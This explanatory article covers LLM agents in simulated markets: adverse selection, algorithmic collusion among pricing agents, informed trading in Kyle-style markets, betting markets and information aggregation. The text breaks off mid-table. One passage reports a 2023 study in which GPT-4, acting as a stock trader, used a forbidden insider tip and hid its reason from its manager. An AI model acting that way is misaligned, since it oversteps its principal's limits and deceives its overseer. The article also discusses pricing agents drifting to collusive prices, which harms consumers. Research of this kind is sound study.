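# Private information and collusion among LLM agents in simulated markets

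## What do adverse selection and collusion mean in a market of LLM agents?

A market of LLM agents is a simulated market whose buyers, sellers or traders are programs that run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Economists and computer scientists use these markets to study two old problems of trade, adverse selection and collusion. Adverse selection is the tendency of better-informed parties to trade just when the terms are bad for the other side. For example, at the price of an average used car, the owner of a faulty one is more eager to sell than the owner of a sound one. Collusion occurs when firms that would otherwise compete hold back from doing so, and economists call it tacit when the firms manage it without an agreement or any communication. Economic theory makes exact predictions about both problems, so researchers can compare the agents'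 behaviour with them.

These questions now apply to real markets. Robinhood, a large American retail broker, announced on 27 May that customers could connect their own AI agents to a separate account and let them trade, at first in shares only (Robinhood, 2026). On 29 September, it said that over 150,000 customers had such accounts (Robinhood, 2026). *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) notes that several airlines, including Delta, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

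### How a simulation runs

A language model turns text into text. To make it an agent, a researcher writes a program that sends the model a description of a situation, extracts a decision from the reply, calculates the outcome for everyone in the market, and sends the model an updated description.

In the pricing experiment of Fish and colleagues, each firm's price is set by an LLM agent over 300 periods. In each period the model receives a prompt with the agent's goal (to maximise the user's profit in the long run), the cost of making one unit, and a warning against prices above a certain ceiling. The prompt also includes every firm's prices and the agent's own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, along with notes the agent wrote to itself the period before. Apart from the record of past periods, these notes are the only information carried over from earlier calls to the model. The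 model replies with its reasoning, new notes and a price. The program then puts both firms' prices into a demand formula that neither agent sees and computes sales and profits. The agents cannot send each other messages, and the prompt does not reveal that the rival is also a computer program.

Private information is a fact about value, quality or cost that one side of a trade has and the other lacks. In a market of LLM agents, researchers supply it through the prompt. For example, they can state in the seller's prompt that its product is defective and leave this out of the buyer's. This gives them more control over each trader's information than they would have with real traders, but it also makes the wording of the prompt part of the experiment.

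Most agents in this literature are prompted agents, which act on instructions alone. Researchers create a trained agent by also adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its replies, using rewards based on its results in the market. Replies vary between runs even under identical prompts, so researchers can conclude little from a single market. Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets for each version of their prompt.

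### Four ways to trade

Four kinds of market recur in the experiments. In a posted-price market, sellers set a price and buyers decide whether to buy at that price. The buyers may also be LLM agents, or a formula may determine demand instead.

In a double auction, both buyers and sellers make offers. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, ran one with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each agent had one unit to trade and a private limit, which was the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept without a loss. At each step, the program picks an agent at random and shows it its own limit, the best current bid and ask, and the market's history. If a buyer's bid reaches the best ask, the trade happens immediately at the ask price. If it only beats the best bid, it replaces that bid, and the program rejects anything lower. The same rules apply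 to sellers in reverse.

The third setting has a market maker, the party that quotes prices and takes the other side of traders' orders. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the market maker is a fixed rule that quotes a 0.5% spread around a reference price, which moves with the balance of buying and selling. LLM traders trade alongside noise traders, who buy or sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) instead uses an automated market maker, a formula that accepts any order and shifts the price after each one. The choice is partly practical, since a language model has no lasting memory and cannot wait for an order to fill.

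Finally, bargaining involves one buyer and one seller. Either one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, or both name a price and trade if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's.

The trading rule affects how much LLM agents gain from trade. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested the same agents, with the same values and costs, under five different rules. The agents realised 88.6% of the possible gains in a call market, which collects sealed bids and asks and clears them all together. They realised 71.5% in a double auction, about 66% when one side posted prices, and 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs. The effect varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 100% in the call market and 35.2% in the double auction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in the double auction than in the call market. The markets were very small (four buyers and four sellers, five periods,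 ten markets for each model and rule), so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but a finding under one trading rule should not be assumed to hold under another.

### How hidden quality can stop trade

Adverse selection requires that what the informed side knows also bear on the good's value to the other side. The lost trades in Chupilkin's markets are not a case of it, because each agent's private information was its own value or cost, which had no bearing on what the good was worth to anyone else. Private information of this kind can still prevent worthwhile trades. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 proof that no bargaining rule secures every worthwhile trade as long as traders can walk away and can misstate their values, and nobody subsidises the market.

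George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars gives the classic example of adverse selection. In a simple numerical version, a car's quality q is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The car is worth q to its owner and 1.5q to a buyer, so every sale would create value. The owner knows q, but the buyer knows only its distribution.

Suppose buyers offer 0.75, which is what a car of average quality is worth to them (1.5 × 0.5). Owners whose cars are worth more than 0.75 to them won't sell. The cars still on sale have an average quality of 0.375, so on average they are worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. If buyers cut their offer to 0.56, more owners withdraw, the average quality falls to 0.28, and the average car is worth 0.42 to a buyer. At any price p up to 1, the average quality on offer is p/2, which is worth 0.75p to the buyer, so the buyer loses a quarter of the price on average. A sensible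 buyer therefore offers nothing and the market closes, even though every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

The market would not collapse if the owners were also ignorant of the quality. They would value a car at 0.5 on average and buyers would value it at 0.75, so any price in between would suit both. The market can also survive when owners do know the quality. If a car is worth kq to the buyer instead of 1.5q, the buyer at least breaks even on average when k is 2 or more.

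Adverse selection can reduce trade without ending it. Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026), in *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, study a seller who knows the quality of an item and proposes a price to a buyer who does not. In one of their examples, quality is either 1 or 2, buyer and seller differ in how much they care about it, and the equilibrium they work out achieves two thirds of the possible gains from trade. The loss arises partly because some sellers of good items have to ask more than they would like. If they asked less, sellers of poor items would imitate them, and buyers would no longer trust the price as a sign of quality. In another example, the seller learns only whether quality is below some low threshold. In one equilibrium, only sellers who learn that it is below the threshold trade, and the gains from trade approach zero as the threshold falls and such sellers become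 rarer. Low trade in an experiment with LLM agents therefore doesn't prove that the buyers reason badly, because buyers who reason perfectly may trade just as little. The right comparison is with the equilibrium of the particular set-up.

### How a market maker protects itself

A market maker in shares is in the position of Akerlof's buyer, except that it can quote two prices. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom worked out in 1985 how far apart those prices must be. Nakamura (2026), in *The Privacy Subsidy in Glosten-Milgrom*, extends their model to a market maker that sometimes misreads whether an order is a purchase or a sale. If the market maker never misreads an order, the derivation gives the textbook result.

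Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. A share m of traders are informed, meaning they know the value, and they buy when it is 1 and sell when it is 0. The rest are noise traders, who buy or sell on a coin toss. The next trader buys with probability m + (1 − m)/2 = (1 + m)/2 if the value is 1, and with probability (1 − m)/2 if it is 0. Since both values were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (1 + m)/2 that the asset is worth 1 after a purchase. The market maker therefore breaks even when it sells at (1 + m)/2, which is its ask. By the same reasoning, it breaks even when it buys at (1 − m)/2, which is its bid. The difference between the two prices, called the spread, is m.

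With m = 0.2, the ask is 0.60, the bid 0.40 and the spread 0.20. An informed trader gains 0.40 on each trade, by paying 0.60 for something worth 1 or by receiving 0.40 for something worth 0. A noise trader loses half the spread, 0.10, on average. Out of 100 trades, the 20 informed ones gain 8 in total and the other 80 lose 8, so the market maker breaks even and the informed traders' gains come from the noise traders. A market maker who quoted 0.50 to everybody would lose 10 over the same trades. If every trader were informed, the ask would be 1 and the bid 0, and the market would collapse as Akerlof described.

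Each trade also moves the quotes. After one purchase, the market maker puts the chance that the value is 1 at 0.60, and repeating the calculation from there gives a bid of 0.50 and an ask of about 0.69. Trading thus brings private information into the price, which economists call information aggregation. In Albert Kyle's model, also from 1985, the informed trader hides its orders among those of noise traders, and the market maker sets the price from the total of all orders.

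Not every simulated market maker has this protection. The one in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* follows a rule that keeps the spread at 0.5% even when there are more informed traders. The profits of well-informed agents in such a market partly reflect the rule that the researchers chose for the market maker.

### Competitive prices, cartel prices and the threat between them

Collusion is between parties on the same side of the market, and most experiments on it use the same small model of two firms. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello introduced this model to the field in 2020 to study Q-learners, simple reinforcement-learning programs that keep a table of the reward each action has earned. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) calls the model the standard benchmark for research on algorithmic collusion.

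Each firm makes a slightly different product at a cost of 1 per unit and sets a price p. The product's appeal, A = e^((2 − p)/0.25), falls steeply as the price rises. In Fish and colleagues' scaling, firm 1 sells 100 × A₁/(A₁ + A₂ + 1) units. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm, and it keeps even a monopolist's most profitable price finite.

Two prices serve as landmarks. The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, the point at which neither firm gains by changing its own price alone. The cartel benchmark is the price that maximises the two firms' joint profit. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, puts the competitive price at 1.473 and the monopoly price at 1.925. The competitive price lies well above cost because the products differ and a firm that charges a little more keeps some of its customers.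 A price above cost is therefore no sign of collusion in this model. The demand formula yields the following sales and profits:

| Prices | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms charge 1.473 | 47 each | 22.3 each |
| Both firms charge 1.925 | 36 each | 33.7 each |
| One firm cuts to 1.66, the other stays at 1.925 | 62 and 22 | 41.2 and 20.1 |

To compare experiments, researchers convert prices to an index, which is the observed price minus the competitive price, divided by the monopoly price minus the competitive price. The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), the average price of 1.6461 has an index of 0.383. The competitive and monopoly prices change with the number of firms. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that they are 1.33 and 2.05 with four firms,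 so the same average price would have an index of 0.44.

Some studies base the index on profit instead, and the two versions can give very different results. If both firms in the duopoly charged 2.40, the price index would be about 2, but the profit index would be about −0.2 because so many customers would leave that each firm would earn less than under competition. A negative profit index can therefore result from either a price war or extreme overpricing, so *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports both indexes.

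The last row of the table contains the difficulty that any cartel faces: whoever undercuts earns more, at least for a while. What can hold the high price in place is a threat. Suppose each firm keeps to the cartel price as long as the other does, and returns to the competitive price for good after any cut. Write C for the profit per round under collusion, D for the profit in the round of undercutting, N for the competitive profit, and δ for the discount factor, the weight a firm gives to a unit of profit in the next round relative to one now. Keeping to the cartel price is worth C/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). The first is at least as large as the second when

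δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

With D = 80, C = 50 and N = 30, the threshold is 30/50 = 0.6. At exactly 0.6, colluding and undercutting are both worth 125. At 0.5, undercutting is worth 110 and colluding only 100, so collusion breaks down. The profits in the table above give a threshold of about 0.39, so even fairly impatient firms could sustain the monopoly price in the standard duopoly.

A prompted agent has no observable discount factor. It is told to pursue long-run profit, and the formula shows only when restraint would be profitable for a firm that discounts future profits. Researchers also differ on what counts as collusion. Fish and colleagues define it broadly, to include any case where learning programs arrive at prices above the competitive level without people designing them to. The strict definition requires enforcement, meaning that rivals respond to undercutting in a way that makes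 it unprofitable. Establishing this requires testing how agents react to a price cut. Two agents that settle at 1.65 because neither ever tried a lower price would have the same price index as two that stay there because they expect a lower price to start a price war.

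## How do LLM agents trade when they know more than the market?

An informed trader's orders move the price against it, so it earns less per unit the more it trades. Kyle's 1985 model quantifies this effect and gives the most profitable order. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) puts LLM agents into a repeated version of the model and compares their orders and profits with the best possible ones.

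### Why an informed trader holds back

In each period the asset has a value v, measured relative to its average, with a standard deviation of 1. Each informed trader sees v and places an order x, which is positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. Noise traders add a random order with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. The market maker sees only the order flow y, the sum of all these orders, and sets the price at p = λy. The price impact λ is how far one more unit ordered moves the price. A trader who orders x earns (v − p)x.

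A single informed trader who orders x units expects a price of λx, because the noise averages out, and a profit of (v − λx)x. If v is 1 and λ is 0.5, an order of 2 would raise the expected price to 1, the asset's full value, and earn nothing on average. An order of 0.5 would get a better expected price, 0.25, but the trader would buy fewer units and expect to earn only 0.375. The best order is 1, which brings the expected price to 0.5 and the expected profit to 0.5. In general, expected profit peaks at x = v/(2λ), where the order moves the expected price halfway to the asset's value.

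The market maker must set λ so that it breaks even, which means the price must be its best linear estimate of v from the order flow y. If the informed orders add up to Bv, that estimate is y × B/(B² + s²), so λ = B/(B² + s²). The trader's rule gives B = 1/(2λ). Solving the two equations gives B = s and λ = 1/(2s).

Tran and Yu call a trader's order per unit of value its intensity. A lone trader's best intensity is s, the volume of noise. More noise makes informed orders harder to pick out, so the market maker moves the price less for each unit ordered. In the model, a smaller price response means a deeper market, and a trader who notices that depth has doubled should double its orders.

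With I informed traders, each has to allow for the price impact of the others. If the others each order bv, the best reply is x = (v − λ(I − 1)bv)/(2λ). In equilibrium every trader orders bv, which gives b = 1/((I + 1)λ), and combining this with the market maker's equation gives

b = s/√I.

At s = 1, the competitive intensity is 1 for one trader, 0.71 each for two and 0.58 each for three. With more traders, each orders less but together they order more, so the expected price rises from half of v with one trader to two thirds with two and three quarters with three. Competition therefore moves more of the traders' information into the price and makes that information less profitable. A lone trader earns 0.50 per period on average, while two earn 0.24 each.

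Two traders could do better by agreeing to order less. In their main runs with language models, Tran and Yu keep λ at its competitive value, which is 0.47 for two traders at s = 1. Traders in a cartel then each trade with intensity 0.53 instead of 0.71 and earn 0.265 instead of 0.236, or 9/8 of the competitive profit. A trader who cheats by raising its intensity to 0.80 while the other stays at 0.53 earns 0.298 and leaves its partner with 0.199. When cheating leads to a permanent return to competition, the cartel holds only if the discount factor is at least 0.53, compared with about 0.39 in the standard pricing duopoly.

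Because λ is fixed, noise traders lose λs² per period whatever the informed traders do, so the cartel's extra profit comes from the market maker. If the market maker adjusted its pricing rule, each cartel member would trade 0.50 and the cartel would earn only about 6% more than under competition.

### Models that ignore the depth of the market

Tran and Yu's prompt describes the market in plain words and tells the agent to maximise its total profit. The agent learns v at the start of each period but isn't told the market maker's rule. It also gets a note it wrote in the previous period and a history of up to 30 periods, with the value, its own order, the total order flow, the price and its profit. An agent could work out λ from this history by dividing a period's price by its total order flow. In Tran and Yu's sample prompt, order flows of 0.87, 1.10 and 0.46 go with prices of 0.41, 0.52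 and 0.22, so λ is about 0.47 each time.

The simplest test has one informed trader in markets of different depths. The table gives the trading intensity of several models in a thin market (s = 0.5) and a deep one (s = 2). The elasticity is the percentage by which a model's orders grow when s grows by 1%, and it should be 1. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| Model | Intensity at s = 0.5 | Intensity at s = 2 | Elasticity |
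|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.49 | 1.75 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.4-nano with reasoning | 0.48 | 1.88 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Without reasoning, none of the seven models that Tran and Yu tested came close to scaling its orders with market depth. Their elasticities were between 0.03 and 0.34. The Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters did no better than the one with 8 billion, but a given model did better with reasoning than without it.

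To test whether the weaker models had simply failed to estimate λ, Tran and Yu stated the market maker's rule in the prompt. Between s = 0.5 and s = 2, this raised Qwen3-8B's elasticity only from 0.15 to 0.21 and Mistral-7B's from 0.09 to 0.13, so these models could not use the price impact even when they knew it. Rewording the prompt had more effect on how much they traded. At s = 0.5, Qwen3-8B's intensity ranged from 0.66 to 1.32 across four versions with the same information, but its elasticity never exceeded 0.29. The failure to scale is therefore more robust to the prompt's wording than the intensity is.

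A trader that orders the same amount in every market will look greedy in some and restrained in others. Two Qwen3-8B agents without reasoning show how far this can go:

| Noise volume s | Competitive intensity | Cartel intensity | Qwen3-8B's intensity | Profit as a multiple of the competitive profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.80 | −4.46 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

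The two agents' orders hardly changed between the thin market and the deep one. In the thin market, they ordered so much that the expected price overshot the asset's value by about half, and they lost money on information that should have made them a profit. In the deep market, they ordered less than a cartel would, so someone who saw only that market might conclude that they had learned to hold back for their joint benefit.

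The agents also responded wrongly to competition. In theory, a trader at s = 1 should cut its intensity from 1 to 0.71 when a second informed trader arrives, but Qwen3-8B traded at 0.66 alone and 0.91 with a rival. Tran and Yu traced the rise to the prompt by telling a lone trader that others might also know v. This raised its intensity by about 0.30, and adding an actual rival under the same wording made no measurable difference. The mention of informed competitors may prompt the model to hurry, but the experiment doesn't show why the wording had this effect.

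### The right average order can still lose money

None of the prompted agents earned significantly more than the competitive profit, and many earned far less. Measuring intensity alone would have hidden some of these losses. A trader that misses its best order by e loses λe² in expected profit whether the order is too large or too small, so errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average order while their losses add up. At s = 1, two Mistral-7B agents traded almost exactly the cartel's amount on average, yet each lost nearly four times what a competitive trader would have earned.

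Reasoning models can have the same problem. Qwen3-8B with reasoning adjusted its orders to market depth almost as it should, with an elasticity of 0.92. But as a lone trader it earned only 45% of the best possible profit in the thin market and 60% in the deep one, because its orders were scattered around the right rule. GPT-5.4-nano with reasoning earned 96% in the deep market, and its notes included a correct estimate of the price impact there, 0.25.

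GPT-5.4-nano adjusted less well to rivals. At s = 2 its intensity was 1.88 alone, 0.92 with one rival and 0.91 with two, compared with competitive levels of 2, 1.41 and 1.15. It seems to have followed a rule of thumb, ordering about half its solo amount whenever it had rivals. With one rival, this is slightly less than a cartel would trade. However, the agents' profit was 0.99 of the competitive level, and when Tran and Yu forced one agent to trade more, the other did not retaliate.

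Only GPT-5.5 matched the competitive intensity in every setting. At s = 2 it traded 2.00 alone, 1.41 with one rival and 1.14 with two. Tran and Yu ran it with low reasoning effort, so a model this strong doesn't seem to need much reasoning to work out its order size. Its profits in these settings were 0.91, 0.90 and 0.90 of the benchmark. The 95% intervals all include 1, so unlucky noise orders could explain the gap. But the intervals also allow a shortfall of about a quarter, because there were only ten sessions of 60 periods and Tran and Yu scored only the second half of each. GPT-5.5 almost certainly orders the right amount, but the evidence that it earns the full profit is weaker.

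### Traders that learn to hide

A trained agent can learn restraint from its losses, while a prompted agent has to reason its way to it. In *Reinforcement Learning in Simulated Financial Markets*, a course project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an informed trader, which was a small neural network, not a language model. The trader received an accurate but imperfect signal of the asset's value. At each step it could buy or sell 100 or 200 units or do nothing, and its only reward was its profit at the end of the episode. A rule-based market maker posted quotes and adjusted them in response to orders.

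Over 3,000 episodes, the trader became profitable and the final price came closer to the asset's value. The trained network bought when its signal was above the price, sold when its signal was below the price, and stopped adding to a position once it was large. When the gap between signal and price was very wide, it ordered less than the maximum. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the trader hiding its information, because a large order would move the price and reveal what it knew, and they compare the behavior to Kyle's model.

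The comparison is loose, because Kyle's trader holds back by the same proportion at every value. Its order keeps growing as the gap widens, and it doesn't trade more cautiously when its information is unusually good. Another possible explanation is that the network had too few examples to learn the best order, since very wide gaps are rare in training. Liu and colleagues base the finding on a map of the network's preferred actions and did not test what larger orders would have earned in those states.

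Liu and colleagues also tested whether outsiders could notice the informed trader, this time in a market with two market makers that also learned. They trained a classifier to tell from public quotes whether the trader's signal was genuine or unrelated to the asset's value. It was right about half the time, no better than guessing, and did no better when they removed the informed trader's orders altogether. They conclude that competing market makers absorb the information without leaving a trace in the quotes. But the classifier may simply be poor, since it couldn't detect the absence of a major trader and they did not show that it could recognise informed trading in any market.

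Agents trained with reinforcement learning don't always learn this restraint. Small language models that Tran and Yu trained in the Kyle market could settle on ordering exactly v regardless of what their rivals did. By contrast, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studied Q-learners that traded little, which raised the question of whether they were colluding.

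### What a signal is worth in a betting market

In Kyle's market, the value of private information depends on noise and on rivals. Repeated betting lets researchers measure the value of the signal itself, using a principle John Kelly worked out in 1956. Suppose a gambler bets on a fair coin each round, a correct bet doubles the stake, and a private signal is right 80% of the time. Betting everything on the signalled side gives the highest average winnings, but the gambler loses everything the first time the signal is wrong. Wealth grows fastest in the long run if the gambler bets all of it each round in proportion to their beliefs, with 80% on the signalled side and 20% on the other.

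The gambler's wealth is then multiplied by 1.6 when the signal is right and by 0.4 when it is wrong. Since wealth multiplies from round to round, growth is the average of the logarithms:

0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.193.

Growth is measured in nats, and 0.193 nats multiplies the gambler's wealth by about 1.21 each round, or nearly sevenfold over ten rounds. This growth rate equals the information the signal carries about the coin. A worthless signal gives no growth, and a perfect one gives ln 2 = 0.693 nats, which doubles the gambler's wealth each round. Signals that are wrong 10% and 25% of the time give 0.368 and 0.131 nats.

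These figures assume that the gambler knows how accurate its signal is. A gambler that bets 95% of its wealth on the signalled side, as if the signal were right 95% of the time, would expect its wealth to grow by 0.495 nats per round, but it actually grows by only 0.053.

The same principle applies when agents bet against one another. In a parimutuel market, as at a racetrack, all stakes go into a pool, and those who bet on the actual outcome split the pool in proportion to their stakes on that outcome. Each round multiplies an agent's wealth by the fraction of it the agent bet on the outcome, divided by the market's average fraction. The average is the same for everyone, so it cancels out when we compare two agents. If both bet in line with correct beliefs, the difference between their growth rates equals the difference in their information. For example, an agent whose signal is wrong 10%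 of the time should gain 0.237 nats per round on one whose signal is wrong 25% of the time, which means the ratio of their wealth should grow by a factor of about 1.27 per round.

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested this law on Claude Opus 4.8. Qian, an independent researcher, pre-registered the test by publishing the predictions and pass marks before the runs. Three random bits gave the world eight equally likely states. Agents saw different bits, overlapping pairs of bits, the same bit or unreliable readings, and stated a probability for each state. Qian averaged 12 replies for each signal, then calculated the information implied by the probabilities and the growth that bets based on them would earn in a parimutuel pool.

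The law passed narrowly, with a largest difference between the two gaps of 0.0457 nats against a limit of 0.05. Qian computed both growth and information from the model's stated probabilities, and for exact probabilities the law is a mathematical identity. The result therefore shows that Opus 4.8 can turn a clearly described signal into nearly correct probabilities, but not that it will bet according to them.

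The same method showed that the model could combine two signals that were uninformative separately. One signal was a coin toss, and the other was the hidden bit, flipped or left alone depending on that toss, so the model needed both to work out the bit. Shown both, Opus 4.8 gave probabilities that scored 0.621 nats out of a possible 0.693.

Qian also ran live markets of 40 rounds in which the agents placed bets and their wealth changed. In one, three agents read the same bit through sensors that were wrong 0%, 10% and 25% of the time. The agent with the perfect sensor ended with at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs. The law predicts an outcome this lopsided, because an advantage of 0.325 nats per round over the next-best agent multiplies relative wealth by more than 400,000 in 40 rounds.

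The failure came in a market that included two agents with identical signals. They should have finished equally rich, and Qian's criterion was a gap of at most 10% in four of five runs. Only two runs met it. In two others the gap was 50% and 100% of the average share, and the fifth had no score because nobody had bet on the outcome that occurred. Qian explains that the agents bet everything at once, so a single round in which the two chose differently could permanently eliminate one of them. The agents failed to act on their beliefs. An agent that knows one bit out of three should regard four states as equally likely and spread its money over all of them, so that it always has some money on the winning state and can't be wiped out. Qian suggests a market with smaller bets or a minimum level of wealth, but such a market would protect the agents from the mistake that the experiment uncovered.

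All of these experiments used small markets, and Qian tested only one model, but the results suggest that a strong model is more likely to misjudge how much to trade than to misunderstand its private information.

### The insider tip of 2023

In the markets above, the agent is supposed to use its private information. An older and better-known experiment tested whether a model would use information it had been told was off limits. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, had GPT-4 act as a stock trader for a fictional company that needed better results. The model received an insider tip about a merger, knowing that management disapproved of insider trading. It traded on the tip and then hid the real reason from its manager. The experiment tests obedience and honesty, and because the tip was plainly lucrative,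 it reveals little about how skilfully a model trades on an advantage. The prompts in Tran and Yu's and Qian's markets present the private signal as the model's to use, so those results can't show whether later models still behave as GPT-4 did.

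## Can agents without the information work it out from prices and bids?

An agent without private information can learn from the trades of those who have it. When every trader does this, the price can come to reflect facts that no single trader knew, but this information aggregation depends on traders reasoning about one another. To learn from a purchase, a trader has to infer what the buyer knew and, if the buyer was reacting to an earlier trade, what the buyer had learned from it.

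Game theorists call players who skip this step cursed. In *Cursed Rationalizability*, Cohen and Li (2026) describe a cursed player as one who knows how often others take each action and how likely each state of the world is, but treats the two as unrelated. In Akerlof's car market, a cursed buyer who offers p knows that a share p of owners will accept, yet still expects a car of average quality, worth 0.75 to it. It offers 0.375 because that maximizes the profit it expects, p × (0.75 − p). Only owners of cars with a quality below 0.375 accept, so the average car it buys is worth 0.28 to it, and it loses about 0.09 per purchase. People make the same mistake in laboratory versions of this game, where Cohen and Li note that buyers bid far above the equilibrium price.

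### A market that pays for information

Galanis tested whether LLM agents can make these inferences. Three agents bet on whether a company's profits will exceed 1 million. The answer depends on three signals, such as whether sales in country A will exceed 1 million, and each signal is equally likely to be Yes or No. All the agents know how the signals determine the answer. Each sees only some of the signals, but together they always have enough information to work out the answer. One agent trades per round, in a fixed order, for three, six or nine rounds, so trader 3 always moves last. Each agent starts with £1,000 and can trade Yes shares, which pay £1 if the answer is Yes, and No shares, which pay £1 if it is No.

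The automated market maker uses the logarithmic market scoring rule. A trader who moves the price of Yes from p₀ to p₁ gains b ln(p₁/p₀) if the answer is Yes and b ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it is No. The constant b, which was 100 in this experiment, determines how many shares it takes to move the price.

A trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.9 buys about 220 Yes shares for £161. If the answer is Yes, the shares pay £220 and the trader earns £59, or 0.59b. If it is No, the trader loses the £161, or 1.61b. The trade breaks even on average when the chance of Yes is 73%.

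A trader who puts that chance at 90% expects to earn £37 by moving the price to 0.9, compared with £25 by stopping at 0.7 or £22 by moving it to 0.99. In general, a trader's expected profit is highest when it moves the price exactly to its own belief. A trader who thinks only about the current round therefore has a reason to reveal that belief, and the next trader can read it from the price.

The traders' combined profit depends only on the first and last prices. If they move the price from 0.5 to the true value, the market maker pays them b ln 2, or £69, in total. Unlike Glosten and Milgrom's market maker, this one does not set its prices to break even.

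Galanis's prompt also lists how far various trades would move the price, so the agents don't have to estimate their price impact. Tran and Yu's weaker models could not use their price impact properly even when they knew it.

### Four levels of difficulty

In the easy version, each trader sees one of three signals, and the answer is Yes if at least two of them are Yes. Suppose all three are Yes. Trader 1 puts the chance of Yes at 0.75 and moves the price there. If it had seen a No, it would have moved the price to 0.25, so trader 2 can tell that trader 1 saw a Yes. Trader 2 also saw a Yes, so it knows the answer is Yes and moves the price to 1.

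In the medium and hard versions, the answer is Yes only if all three signals are Yes. In the medium version, trader 3 sees a No, so it knows from its own signal that the answer is No. In the hard version, all three signals are Yes, and trader 3 can be sure of this only by inferring the other two traders' signals from two price moves.

The very hard version is based on the "dirty faces" puzzle, in which people see every face but their own. The answer is Yes if exactly two of the three signals are Yes, and each trader sees two signals but not the third. All three signals are Yes, so the right answer is No. Trader 1 sees two Yes signals, can't tell whether the third is also Yes, and sets the price at 0.5. It would have set the price at 0 if it had seen two Nos. Trader 2 also sees two Yes signals and leaves the price at 0.5.

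Trader 3 must now use the unchanged price to infer the signal it can't see. If that signal were a No, trader 2 would have seen it. Trader 1's price had already shown that trader 1 had not seen two Nos, so trader 2 would have known that its own missing signal was a Yes. It would have counted exactly two Yes signals and moved the price to 1. Since it didn't, the signal trader 3 can't see must be a Yes, and the answer is No.

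A 2012 theorem by Michael Ostrovsky implies that fully rational traders reach the right price at all four levels, given enough rounds. It applies because, at every level, at least one trader will think any given price is wrong while the answer is still uncertain.

Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026, using 12 teams built from eight models. The weakest model was gemma3:4b, a small open model, and the strongest was Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows the correct prices, the price that trader 3 would set if it ignored the others' trades, and the median market's probability for the right answer.

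| Level | Right answer | Correct price after each trader | Trader 3's price from its own signals | Median probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | 0.75 | Close to 1 |
| Medium | No | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Hard | Yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | No | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At the medium and very hard levels, the medians would have been the same if trader 3 had learned nothing from the others. The evidence that agents learn from prices therefore comes from the easy and hard levels, and it is stronger at the easy level. At the hard level, the price in the weakest teams' markets drifted towards 0.75, but it also did so at the very hard level, where the correct price is 0. Galanis attributes these teams' apparent success at the hard level to noisy trading. The price in the strongest teams' markets stayed near 0.5 at both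 levels. Each level used only one combination of signals, so a tendency to drift towards Yes would improve the price at the hard level and worsen it at the very hard level.

The medians also don't show how badly some markets failed. In over 19% of the very hard markets, the final price implied a near-zero probability for the right answer.

Galanis compares the results with experiments on how many steps ahead people reason. In a 2015 experiment, Terri Kneeland estimated that 93% of people act rationally but only 44% are rational to the third order, which requires reasoning about what others believe about others. Markets of people also aggregate information imperfectly. Galanis cites a study of 664 experimental markets by Page and Siemroth, who found that prices included less than half of the traders' private information. No people traded in the four LLM markets, so the comparison is between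 different games.

### Stronger models hesitate instead of guessing

In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in three single-model teams and one mixed team. The table compares these teams with the four most capable teams from January by the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the right price.

| Level | Top four teams, January | Frontier teams, April |
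|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

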